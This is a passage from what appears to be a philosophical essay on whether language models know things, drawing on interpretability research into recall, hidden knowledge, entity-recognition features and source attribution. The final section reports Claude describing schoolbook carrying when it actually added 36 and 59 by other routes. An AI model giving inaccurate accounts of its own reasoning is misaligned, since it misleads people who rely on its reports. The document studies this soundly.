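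The thought experiment shows that training could produce a disconnected model, but not that ordinary training does. People can end up in a similar state. Many English speakers learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition, and they can recite the rule but break it every day. It would be wrong to conclude from this that nothing they can state guides what they do.

There is also some evidence that information inside a token predictor can guide its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers changed the state of a square inside the model, its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that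 the model relied on many local rules of thumb rather than one consistent picture of the game.

Othello-GPT never stated any rules, so it isn't a direct counterexample to Broersen. Models that write out their reasoning come closer, because a rule the model writes down becomes part of the text from which it computes its next move. Writing out steps improves performance on reasoning tasks, but Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that the steps can be a poor guide to whether the final answer is right, so a stated rule may influence the answer less than it appears to.

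### Taking the answers at face value

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start instead from the claim that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions has reason to accept that it has beliefs and intentions.

Cappelen and Dever think many sceptics commit a simple fallacy by moving from "it is autocomplete" to "it is *just* autocomplete". A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it is not just that. They also think it is a mistake to treat odd errors as evidence that a model has no mind. Small children make things up and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever argue that models either have the justification and connection to the world that critics demand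 or don't need them.

These replies refute some bad arguments, but they don't establish that ChatGPT literally answers questions. Drivers say that a navigation system "thinks" they are on the motorway without believing that it has thoughts. Cappelen and Dever argue that talk about ChatGPT is not loose or pretended in this way, but a bibliotechnist is unlikely to accept their starting point. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) shows that one can accept that chatbots' words have meaning without accepting Cappelen and Dever's whole picture of chatbots as thinkers on a par with humans.

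Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They assess models against the main philosophical theories of representation and conclude that models do represent the world. Beliefs and desires require more than representation, because they are supposed to explain stable patterns of action. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they may have such patterns, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive.

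### A result that nobody had to pass on

In October 2026 a model arrived at a result that nobody knew, which should never happen if models only pass on what people know. The result concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with *n* statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Trying them all takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm would need at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

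OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on October 26, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The 2^o(n) in the title describes a running time whose exponent, divided by *n*, shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger.

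The model can't have copied this algorithm from people who already knew it, and many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the assumption that none existed. A bibliotechnist could say that the result followed from mathematics that the people who wrote the training text did know. But people don't know everything that follows from what they know, which is why mathematicians still have theorems to prove. So the comparison with a library fails here, because no library held the result.

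Someone who denies that models know things can compare them to telescopes, which can reveal a moon nobody has seen before without knowing anything about moons. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) use this comparison in *Beyond Epistemia* to argue that a tool can be indispensable to producing knowledge without having beliefs. They object to comparing a lone model with a person supported by instruments, records and colleagues. They hold that the important thing is the whole practice in which people prompt a model, check its output and take responsibility for using it.

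This is a better position than bibliotechnism, but it implies that if the model had written out a complete and correct proof and nobody had read it for a week, nobody would have known the result that week. That sounds right for a telescope pointing at a moon with no one at the eyepiece. It is harder to accept for a proof, because the model would also have produced the reasons why the result is true.

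For the same reason, the case doesn't show that a model can know something it can't explain. A complete proof sets out the evidence for its conclusion. The model may be unable to say which training texts gave it the idea or what computation led to it, but the proof is just as good without that information. An internalist could accept that this model knows the algorithm works and still deny that a model knows a fact it can only assert.

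### What would change their minds

Broersen's claim is the easiest to test. Developers could train a model on prose that states a new rule of chess, but on no games played under that rule, and see whether the model follows the rule when nobody mentions it. If the model did so reliably, Broersen couldn't attribute the agreement between what it says and how it plays to human authors who both stated the rule and played by it.

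The Glasgow philosophers would need to see a model prefer true answers even when false ones would sound more convincing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need evidence that the model has internal states that work like Sita's two concepts, which distinguish the kinds of bat and explain which one the model's word refers to. What could change Cabitza and Colombo's minds is less clear. They place knowledge in the whole practice, so no discovery about a model alone would convince them that it knows anything.

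Their opponents have a similar problem. Cappelen and Dever compare models' errors to human ones, so further errors won't persuade them, and they doubt that looking inside a model can reveal its mental states. They need to say what behaviour would count against their view. Lederman and Mahowald have a clearer test. They would lose their evidence for beliefs if an explanation of "Marion Starlight" that didn't mention intentions were just as simple and predicted the model's further answers just as well.

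Both sides could also use Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, which Millière and Buckner summarise. The state should track the truth, fit logically with the model's other states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide the model's output. If researchers looked hard and found no such states, it would be hard to argue that models believe what they say. If they found them, those who deny that models have beliefs would have to explain what else a belief requires.

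## Can interpretability tell knowing from guessing?

If someone asks a language model where the children's author Astrid Lindgren was born, it will probably answer "Sweden". It may have learned this from texts about her, inferred it only from her Swedish-sounding name, or picked a country more or less at random. The answer looks the same in each case, but interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might be able to tell these cases apart.

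### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the Lindgren example to criticise earlier research, including the tracing experiments of Meng and colleagues, for treating every correct answer as a recalled fact. They sorted completions from GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with three tests:

1. *Is the model completing a fact at all?* The answer must be of the right type, such as a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace. If the model is just continuing ordinary text, the example goes into a comparison group.
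2. *Is the model confident?* The answer must be among its three likeliest in at least five wordings of the prompt. Otherwise it counts as guesswork.
3. *Could a heuristic explain the answer?* The answer may share words with the subject's name, or the name may suggest a nationality. The wording alone may also favour an answer, as when "was born in" leads to "London" whoever the person is.

Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as exact recall only if it was confident, correct and free of these cues, and its subject was popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised the fact. For the heuristics group, they used invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything.

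They then repeated Meng and colleagues' tracing on each group. They also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The results for GPT-2 XL were roughly as follows:

| Kind of completion | Where restoring a state matters most | Fall in probability when the name is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs, at the last token of the name | 80% |
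| Heuristics | No single place | Little or none |
| Guesswork | Late layers, at the end of the prompt | 40% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers, at the end of the prompt | 7% |

A small classifier given only the tracing results sorted completions into the four groups with 72 to 78 percent accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent by chance.

These results partly support Meng and colleagues, since the middle-layer effect is strongest where the model seems to be recalling something. But a mixed batch in which only a third of the examples were exact recall produced the same average pattern. So an average over many correct answers can look like recall even if the model produced most of them in some other way. Of 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues' data that GPT-2 XL gets right, Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 were likely to involve heuristics and that 365 were too obscure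 for the model to have memorised.

This supports the view that knowledge is a causal structure inside the model, because a model can produce the same word through different causes, and an experimenter can find some of the differences. It also helps reliabilists somewhat with the generality problem, since "recalling where Lindgren was born" and "judging by her name" seem to be different processes inside the model. They may still have to accept some heuristics as sources of knowledge, since a Swedish-sounding name is a fairly good guide to where someone was born.

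However, the exact-recall examples all involve well-known subjects, and the heuristics examples all involve people who don't exist. Some of the internal difference may therefore come from how familiar the name is, not from how the model reached its answer. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their tests for heuristics are imperfect, and the tests can only show that a heuristic was available, not that the model used it. They designed the method to collect clear examples of each kind, so it can't reliably classify a particular answer about Lindgren.

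### Ranking the right answer above the wrong ones

A model might also have information that never shows up in its answers. To test for this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, needed a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to give. They take a question, collect correct and incorrect answers to it, and use the model to give each answer a score. Then they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one:

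K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score ÷ all pairs

K is 1 if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and about one half if the scores are random. A full measure of how well a model knows a fact would average K over every wording of the question, but the experiment used one wording per fact.

K depends on the method of scoring. Gekhman and colleagues compared four:

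- the probability that the model would produce the answer
- the same probability adjusted for length, since long answers are otherwise at a disadvantage
- a self-check, in which the model reads the question with a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct (the score is the probability of its saying so)
- a probe that reads the model's hidden state after the question and answer

In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemma 2 9B is asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both count as correct.

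| Answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | Self-check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

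Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By plain probability, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores below all four, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so "Volvo" scores above one fewer wrong answer. In the self-check, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count towards K, and "Volvo" scores above two. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

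Going by its output probabilities, the model would nearly always say that BMW makes the bus, but the probe ranks the possible answers perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues use the term *hidden knowledge* for cases where, over a whole set of facts, a score based on the model's internals ranks answers clearly better than any score based on its output probabilities.

A perfect K shows only that the probe scored the right answers above the wrong ones, and even the right answers can have low scores. The score is the probe's estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. It was only 8 percent for "Volvo" and less than half for "Volvo Buses", so the probe would reject both if it had to classify each answer separately.

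### Answers that never come out

The full experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from Meta, Mistral and Google. Each answered about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another model to mark them, and added the correct answer to the list if it hadn't come up.

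The probe gave a higher average K than any other score for all three models and all four subjects. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best other score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama, largely because Llama was good at the self-check.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. The share was still 7.2 percent after excluding questions where another version of the correct answer had come up or the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1 percent or more.

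Extracting these answers would be useful. The models averaged 21.2 percent correct answers when they generated the most likely token at every step, and letting the probe choose from the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7 percent. When the list of candidates always included a correct answer, the probe chose correctly 32 percent of the time.

A reliabilist who looks only at a model's outputs will say that the model doesn't know a fact if it answers wrongly 1,000 times in a row. One who looks at internal states could disagree, because using them to rank possible answers works better than chance. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and we usually say that someone in that state knows the word.

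Hidden knowledge supports the causal-structure view only if the structure that holds it causes the model's behaviour. Information that a probe can read but the model never uses would fail both Davies's test for tacit knowledge and Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief guide the model's output. The self-check gives better evidence for this view than the probe, because the model uses the information when it judges a proposed answer.

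### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

Researchers train a probe on examples they have labelled correct or incorrect, so its success might be due more to the training than to the model. The probe could learn the facts itself, or it could learn to detect something that usually goes along with correct answers, such as how likely or familiar they are.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to check whether a probe is finding information in a model or memorising the answers. They gave words random labels and trained a probe to predict them. A probe's success on a real task is better evidence about the model if the probe does badly on the random labels, because it is then less likely to have succeeded by memorising.

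In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes failed in very basic ways, for example when the statements contained a "not". A probe that had found what the model takes to be true should have handled negation. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that better training might not be enough, because in any set of examples truth goes together with other properties. One is being the kind of thing people often write, which a language model is likely to represent.

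Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and trained it on 2,000 questions that didn't overlap with the test questions. It is very hard to see how such a probe could have learned who married whom in the test set, so if the probe used facts at all, they must have come from the model.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried to stop the probe from learning the wrong property. They took the wrong training answers from the model itself, because a probe trained on absurd answers might only learn to spot absurdity. They used training questions that the model could already answer. Otherwise, most correct answers would have come from questions the model knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't, so the probe could have learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. Since K compares answers to the same question, a general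 sense that a question is hard can't raise the score. They didn't test how much these precautions mattered.

The probe sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. The probe might have learned to favour whatever the model finds likely, because its correct training examples were the model's own first-choice answers and its incorrect ones came from a much more random setting. But that preference would have counted against the correct answers the model never produced.

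Other shortcuts would have helped it. The correct answers in the training data and those that Gekhman and colleagues added to the test lists matched the database's spelling exactly, which might have made tidy names look correct. This is unlikely to explain everything, because many of the wrong answers were tidy names too. The Volvo example has a more noticeable weakness, which is that both correct answers contain "Volvo", a word in the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also have scored 8/8. Saynova and colleagues screened for this heuristic, among others. It wouldn't work for most questions about spouses, but it makes this example poor evidence that the model knows anything about buses.

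A good way to check for shortcuts is to test probes on unfamiliar and misleading examples, and to compare them with classifiers that never see the model's internals. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent* for a different property, what a user's request requires. Their probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world (as booking a flight does). Across four models, the probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of 920 test requests, including 400 from subject areas held back from that part of the training data.

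Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that someone has to check a live inventory, but the number is in the request. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points, so they weren't just detecting words like "current".

This shows that some probes pick up more than surface features, but truth probes may not, since it is presumably much easier to detect what kind of task a request involves than whether an obscure claim is true. Truth probes should have to pass similar tests before anyone treats their scores as a record of what a model knows.

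### Facts that a model can recall only in some contexts

Researchers can avoid the argument about probes by giving a model an easier way to produce the answer and seeing whether it can.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They separate *encoding*, which is a fact's being stored in the weights, from *recall*, which is being able to produce it when asked. Each question gets eight answers, and the model passes if more than half of the answers that can be marked right or wrong are right. Then:

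- The model *encodes* the fact if it passes in **some** original context. It reads the Wikipedia text that leads up to the answer, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
- The model *knows* the fact if it passes on **every** one of four questions without that text. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

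The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But they failed the stricter test on about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer straight away, and on about 11 or 12 percent when they could write out some reasoning first.

Failure to recall encoded facts was most common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least popular fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6 percent of those from the most popular pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least popular.

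Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled the answer to 82.9 percent of questions that followed the order of the original text and 74 percent of reversed ones. The difference disappeared when the models chose from a list of answers. So a model that can't come up with "Oasis" may still pick it out, which suggests that it has connected the band and the club in both directions. A single link between two things may therefore exist even if the model can't always use it to produce an answer. This matters for the causal-structure view because the ROME edits worked in only one direction, which seemed to show that models have no such link.

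Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowledge is very strict. Someone who can say at once where Oasis first played, but whose mind goes blank when asked who first played at the Boardwalk, would not know the fact. Most people would say that he knows it but can't think of it. Their word "encodes" is closer to the ordinary meaning of "knows" here, though it may be too generous because the Wikipedia text averages over a hundred words and may contain clues. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess and didn't let the models reason during this test, but they could check further by giving models passages about events that happened after the models were trained.

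Reasoning helped mostly with facts the models had already encoded. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. We might expect a smaller difference if the models had mainly been working out or guessing the answers. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps a model find facts it has stored, though they allow that inference could explain some of the difference.

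### Giving the model the start of the answer

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it if someone gives them the first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models (270 million to 72 billion weights) a similar hint by starting the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model finish.

On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and 40 to 50 percent for 13 of the 16 models. Supplying a random first token made the models less accurate, so the improvement didn't come merely from starting the reply for them.

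But the first token is also a hint. Someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could easily guess "Paris" if told that it starts with "P". To separate hinting from recall, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They tested each question with the start of its own correct answer and with the start of its partner's. They focused on cases where the correct start was not among the model's likely choices, and matched the two starts so that the model had found them about equally likely. A model that was only following hints should treat both starts the same way.

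Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer in 74 percent of cases after the correct start and 78 percent after the wrong one. But the four models tested were more confident in continuing the correct start in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

A rough calculation shows how much hidden recall this might represent. Suppose a model always prefers the correct start when it has the answer stored, and otherwise is equally likely to prefer either start. If it has the answer stored in a share *f* of cases, it will prefer the correct start in *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 of all cases. For this to equal 60 to 67 percent, *f* must be about 20 to 33 percent. Real models won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the result suggests that hints explain many of the corrected errors and stored facts explain some.

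Choosing the more confident continuation recovered between a third and two-thirds of the improvement that the correct start gave. This method works only if someone has already narrowed the choice to two options, one of them correct. When Llama had to search for a start by itself, it usually preferred its own wrong one. An answer that a model can finish but not begin is an awkward case for a reliabilist, because the model succeeds only with help from someone who already knows the answer. The result fits the causal-structure view better, but only as an average over many questions, since a small difference in confidence on one question is weak evidence of whether the model has that fact.

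### Known and unknown names

Models also seem to have internal signals for whether they recognise what someone is asking about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these patterns *features*, and many have a recognisable meaning.

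Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got everything wrong. They then searched for features that were active for only one group, and found one for known entities and one for unknown entities that worked across all four types. The first responds to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the second to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

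These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unknown-entity feature in the smaller model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, instead of only some. It also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. When they increased the known-entity feature, the model made up facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

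A plausible mechanism for part of this involves the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. Some of these heads normally bring facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to the entity's name, so they could bring fewer facts there.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published in March 2025, describes something similar in Claude, the company's own model. Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only if something suppresses this default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the features that suppress it become active when a question is about something Claude knows. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* gives the example of Michael Batkin, an invented person. Claude declined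 to answer a question about him, but it began to make things up when researchers added a signal of familiarity inside the model.

The mechanism can misfire without any interference. When Claude recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, that recognition can be enough to switch off the refusal. VentureBeat explains that this could be why a model gives confident wrong answers about famous people but replies that it knows nothing about obscure ones.

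These features are limited as evidence of knowledge because they respond to a person, a film or a city rather than to particular facts about them. Suppose a model recognises a famous actress, has never learned her birthday and happens to guess it correctly. The known-entity feature would be active and the answer would be confident and true, but the model wouldn't know the date. A model may also know a fact while the unknown-entity feature is active. Forcing that feature on made the model refuse to talk about the basketball player, but it presumably didn't erase anything the model had learned about him. The model was then a bit like Albert, who remembered the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but thought he didn't.

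Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that is closer to doubt about a particular question. It is active in ordinary text about things nobody has disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. They measured it just before a small Gemma model began to answer. Given one question the model went on to get right and one it got wrong, the feature can be used to tell which is which about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This helps predict errors, but the measurement comes before there is an answer to assess, so it can't show that the model has the right one.

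These findings probably help Sosa's version of reliabilism most. His hunter needs to judge which shots are within her ability, and a signal that stops a model from answering about Wilson Brown partly serves that purpose. An internalist might also see the beginnings of access, since the model's behaviour is sensitive to whether it has facts to draw on. But this sensitivity is far from having reasons, since recognising a name as familiar is not the same as having evidence about the person. And when Ferrando and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were sure they knew an entity, the answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and changing the features shifted this only slightly.

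### An experiment that could settle more

In most of these studies, researchers don't know for certain what their models learned. They infer it from page views, correct answers or performance in an easier context, then look for an internal difference. They could avoid this uncertainty by deciding in advance what a model will learn.

Researchers could take two copies of one model and train both further on short biographies of invented people. In the first copy's training data, each person would have the same birthplace across many wordings. In the second's, the birthplaces would be shuffled every time a person appears, so the same names and cities would occur equally often but there would be no stable fact to learn. They would then train a probe on each copy in the same way and test it on people left out of the probe's training.

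If K is high for the first copy and about one half for the second, the probe must be reading something the model learned about those people. If K is high for both, the probe is using a shortcut, since the second copy had no facts about them to learn. Some people with Swedish-sounding names should come from Sweden and others from Peru, to separate recall from heuristics. A model that relies on names will get the Peruvians wrong.

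The researchers should then change whatever the probe reads and observe the model's output. Suppose they change one person's birthplace from Lima to Oslo inside the model. The model might then answer Oslo however the question is worded, name her when asked who comes from Oslo, and use Oslo when planning a visit to her childhood home, while its answers about other people stay the same. That would be much stronger evidence for a causal structure than a probe's score. If the output doesn't change, the comparison with a library looks better, because the information is more like text in a book that nobody has opened.

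Reliabilists would also learn which process produced each answer and could measure how often that process is right. Defenders of the fourth view could accept every result and still say that whatever the model passed on came from the researchers who invented the biographies. An internalist would object that, although the experiment would show that the model recalls "Lima" instead of guessing, the model could do that without any reason to believe the biography.

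## Can a model say truthfully where its answer came from?

Someone who asks "Why do you say that?" may want reasons that support the claim, or may want to know what caused the speaker to make it. Suppose a patient asks a doctor why he recommends a drug, and the doctor cites two good trials. If he chose the drug because its manufacturer had paid for his holiday, and only looked up the trials afterwards, the trials support his recommendation but didn't cause it.

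A model can give good reasons for believing that Paris is the capital of France, but it can't name the texts it learned this from, so tracing them requires methods outside the model. It might still report truthfully whether the answer came from the prompt or its weights, or what steps it took to reach the answer.

### Which question people are asking

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, and a model can supply those. People who complain that models can't explain themselves are instead expecting a report of the network activity that produced the answer. Choi adds that people also explain themselves by giving reasons. Nobody reports which of their neurons fired, because the process that produces the explanation has no access to the brain's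 workings.

Choi is right about many ordinary cases. A pupil who asks a chatbot why 84 isn't prime wants to hear that it is divisible by 2. But an answer's cause can also be described in ordinary terms, without reporting neural activity. The patient wants to know whether the holiday made a difference, not what the doctor's neurons did. A model could likewise reply, for example, that it found the answer in the user's document or followed a hint in the question.

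Users sometimes badly need to know where a model's answer came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) starts with the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer they had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. The airline had no such rule and was held liable for the mistake. It would have helped the customer to learn that the answer didn't come from the airline's policy, but not to hear a plausible reason for the rule.

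*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a separate computation that starts from the answer it has already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses the internal states that led to the answer, and the model could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Even if the explanation contained excellent reasons, the user couldn't tell from it whether the model would have answered differently if those reasons had been bad.

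### Where source reports come from

In their October 2026 experiment, Afendulev and colleagues had models report whether "Paris" came from a document or from the models' own knowledge. They also tested what such *source reports* depend on. The 155 candidate facts concerned capitals, continents, official languages, chemical symbols, authors, painters, composers and inventors. For each fact, the researchers wrote seven one-sentence documents. One stated the fact, two stated a falsehood (such as that the capital of France is Tokyo), two stated a fact about something else, and two were irrelevant remarks like the one about snow.

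They used two sizes each of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion weights. In the main tests, they instructed the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models had learned. A model that read the false document would therefore answer "Tokyo" and then report the document as its source.

Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations of how the model arrives at its report:

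1. It reads the document again and checks whether the answer is there.
2. It compares the answer with what its weights contain. "Tokyo" conflicts with what it learned in training, so the answer must have come from the document.
3. It uses a trace that the earlier computation left behind.

To separate these, they edited the model's *key-value cache*. As a model reads each token, it stores lists of numbers (keys and values) at every layer, and later tokens use them through attention. The numbers stored for a word depend on what came before it, so "Paris" can have different numbers after a sentence about France than after one about snow. An experimenter can therefore change what the model has stored without changing the words in the conversation.

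They let the model answer, edited the cache, and only then asked about the source. The results were the same for all four models:

| Edit made after the answer | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the false document | 0% |
| Replace the false document with an irrelevant fact | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant fact with a document stating the answer | 0% |
| Copy in the question and answer from a run with the other source | 100% |
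| Copy in the question and answer from a run with the same source | 0% |

The first three rows are evidence against the first explanation. The models could quote the replacement document, so they had access to it, but it did not change their reports.

The fourth row also counts against the second explanation. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in two runs, once after reading that Paris is the capital and once after reading about snow. The researchers copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one such run into the other. The question, the answer and the document in the second run stayed the same, so a model that checked its answer against the document or its weights should have given the same report as before. Instead, every report matched the run the entries came from.

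They then looked for the part of the cache responsible. They averaged the difference between runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones, then pushed the stored values in that direction. Strong enough pushes reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports in the two smaller models, while random pushes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. Directions computed from some kinds of fact also worked on others, so they weren't specific to one kind, such as capitals.

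Pushing in the same directions while the model was answering also affected which source it used. When the instructions favoured the document, a push towards memory made OLMo switch to its own knowledge in 71 percent of cases and Qwen in 51 percent. When the instructions favoured memory, the opposite push made OLMo switch to the document in 85 percent of cases and Qwen in 73 percent. So the reports seem to depend on something connected with how the model chooses its source, rather than on a label it adds later.

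A shorter replication with Wikipedia paragraphs gave nearly the same results. Between 97.2 and 100 percent of reports followed the copied cache.

These experiments can show how a model's source report is connected to the actual source of its answer, but not how often such reports are true. Afendulev and colleagues needed a known starting point for each edit, so they kept only runs in which the model had already given the expected answer and the expected report. They also gave the models only two sources to choose from and used only one wording of the question.

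It is also unclear whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the instruction to trust it, but this didn't settle the question. They did establish that the reports depend on more than the answer, since identical answers led to different reports.

### Reading the source from the model's hidden states

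A researcher can also try to find an answer's source without asking the model. Brink and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They needed examples with only one available source, so they first tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, and the model had to complete a sentence from its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, and the model had to read it there.

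This produced roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model. The best probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for classifiers given only the text. A simpler probe that combined information from several layers was also 92 to 99 percent accurate on two other sets of questions without further training.

However, Brink and colleagues' examples may have given the probe a shortcut. The name appeared in the passage only when the passage, rather than the model's weights, was the source, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the name was there. To test for this, Brink and colleagues took questions the models could answer from memory and supplied passages that mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex one's fell to 0.54, barely better than chance. So the simpler probe had learned something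 beyond the shortcut, but it seems to have used the shortcut too.

This makes another of their results hard to interpret. When both the passage and the weights contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1 percent of answers to the passage. Nobody knows the true source in these cases. Models may tend to take an answer from the passage when they can, and the probe may also have been responding partly to the presence of the name again. It is similarly uncertain whether Afendulev and colleagues' trace shows what the model used or only what was available to it.

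The probes could still help warn people about errors. Errors rose by up to about 70 percent when a model seemed to rely on an irrelevant passage but should have relied on its weights, and by about 30 percent when it seemed to rely on its weights but needed the passage. An airline could use such a signal to check doubtful answers against its policy. The airline would then have access to the source of the answer, though the model still might not.

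### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known false self-report concerns how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy made of features that are easier to interpret, followed how these features affected one another, and checked examples by changing features in the original model.

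They found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two routes give 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it claimed to have used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too, and found the same two routes as before.

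Claude's account is only partly true as a description of what happened. Claude did use a memorised result for 6 plus 9, but there was no sign of the carrying step. The account fully justifies the answer, because anyone who follows it can see that the answer must be 95. So Claude gave a good reply to the question Choi thinks people usually ask, which is about justification, but "how did you get that?" is plainly a question about what happened.

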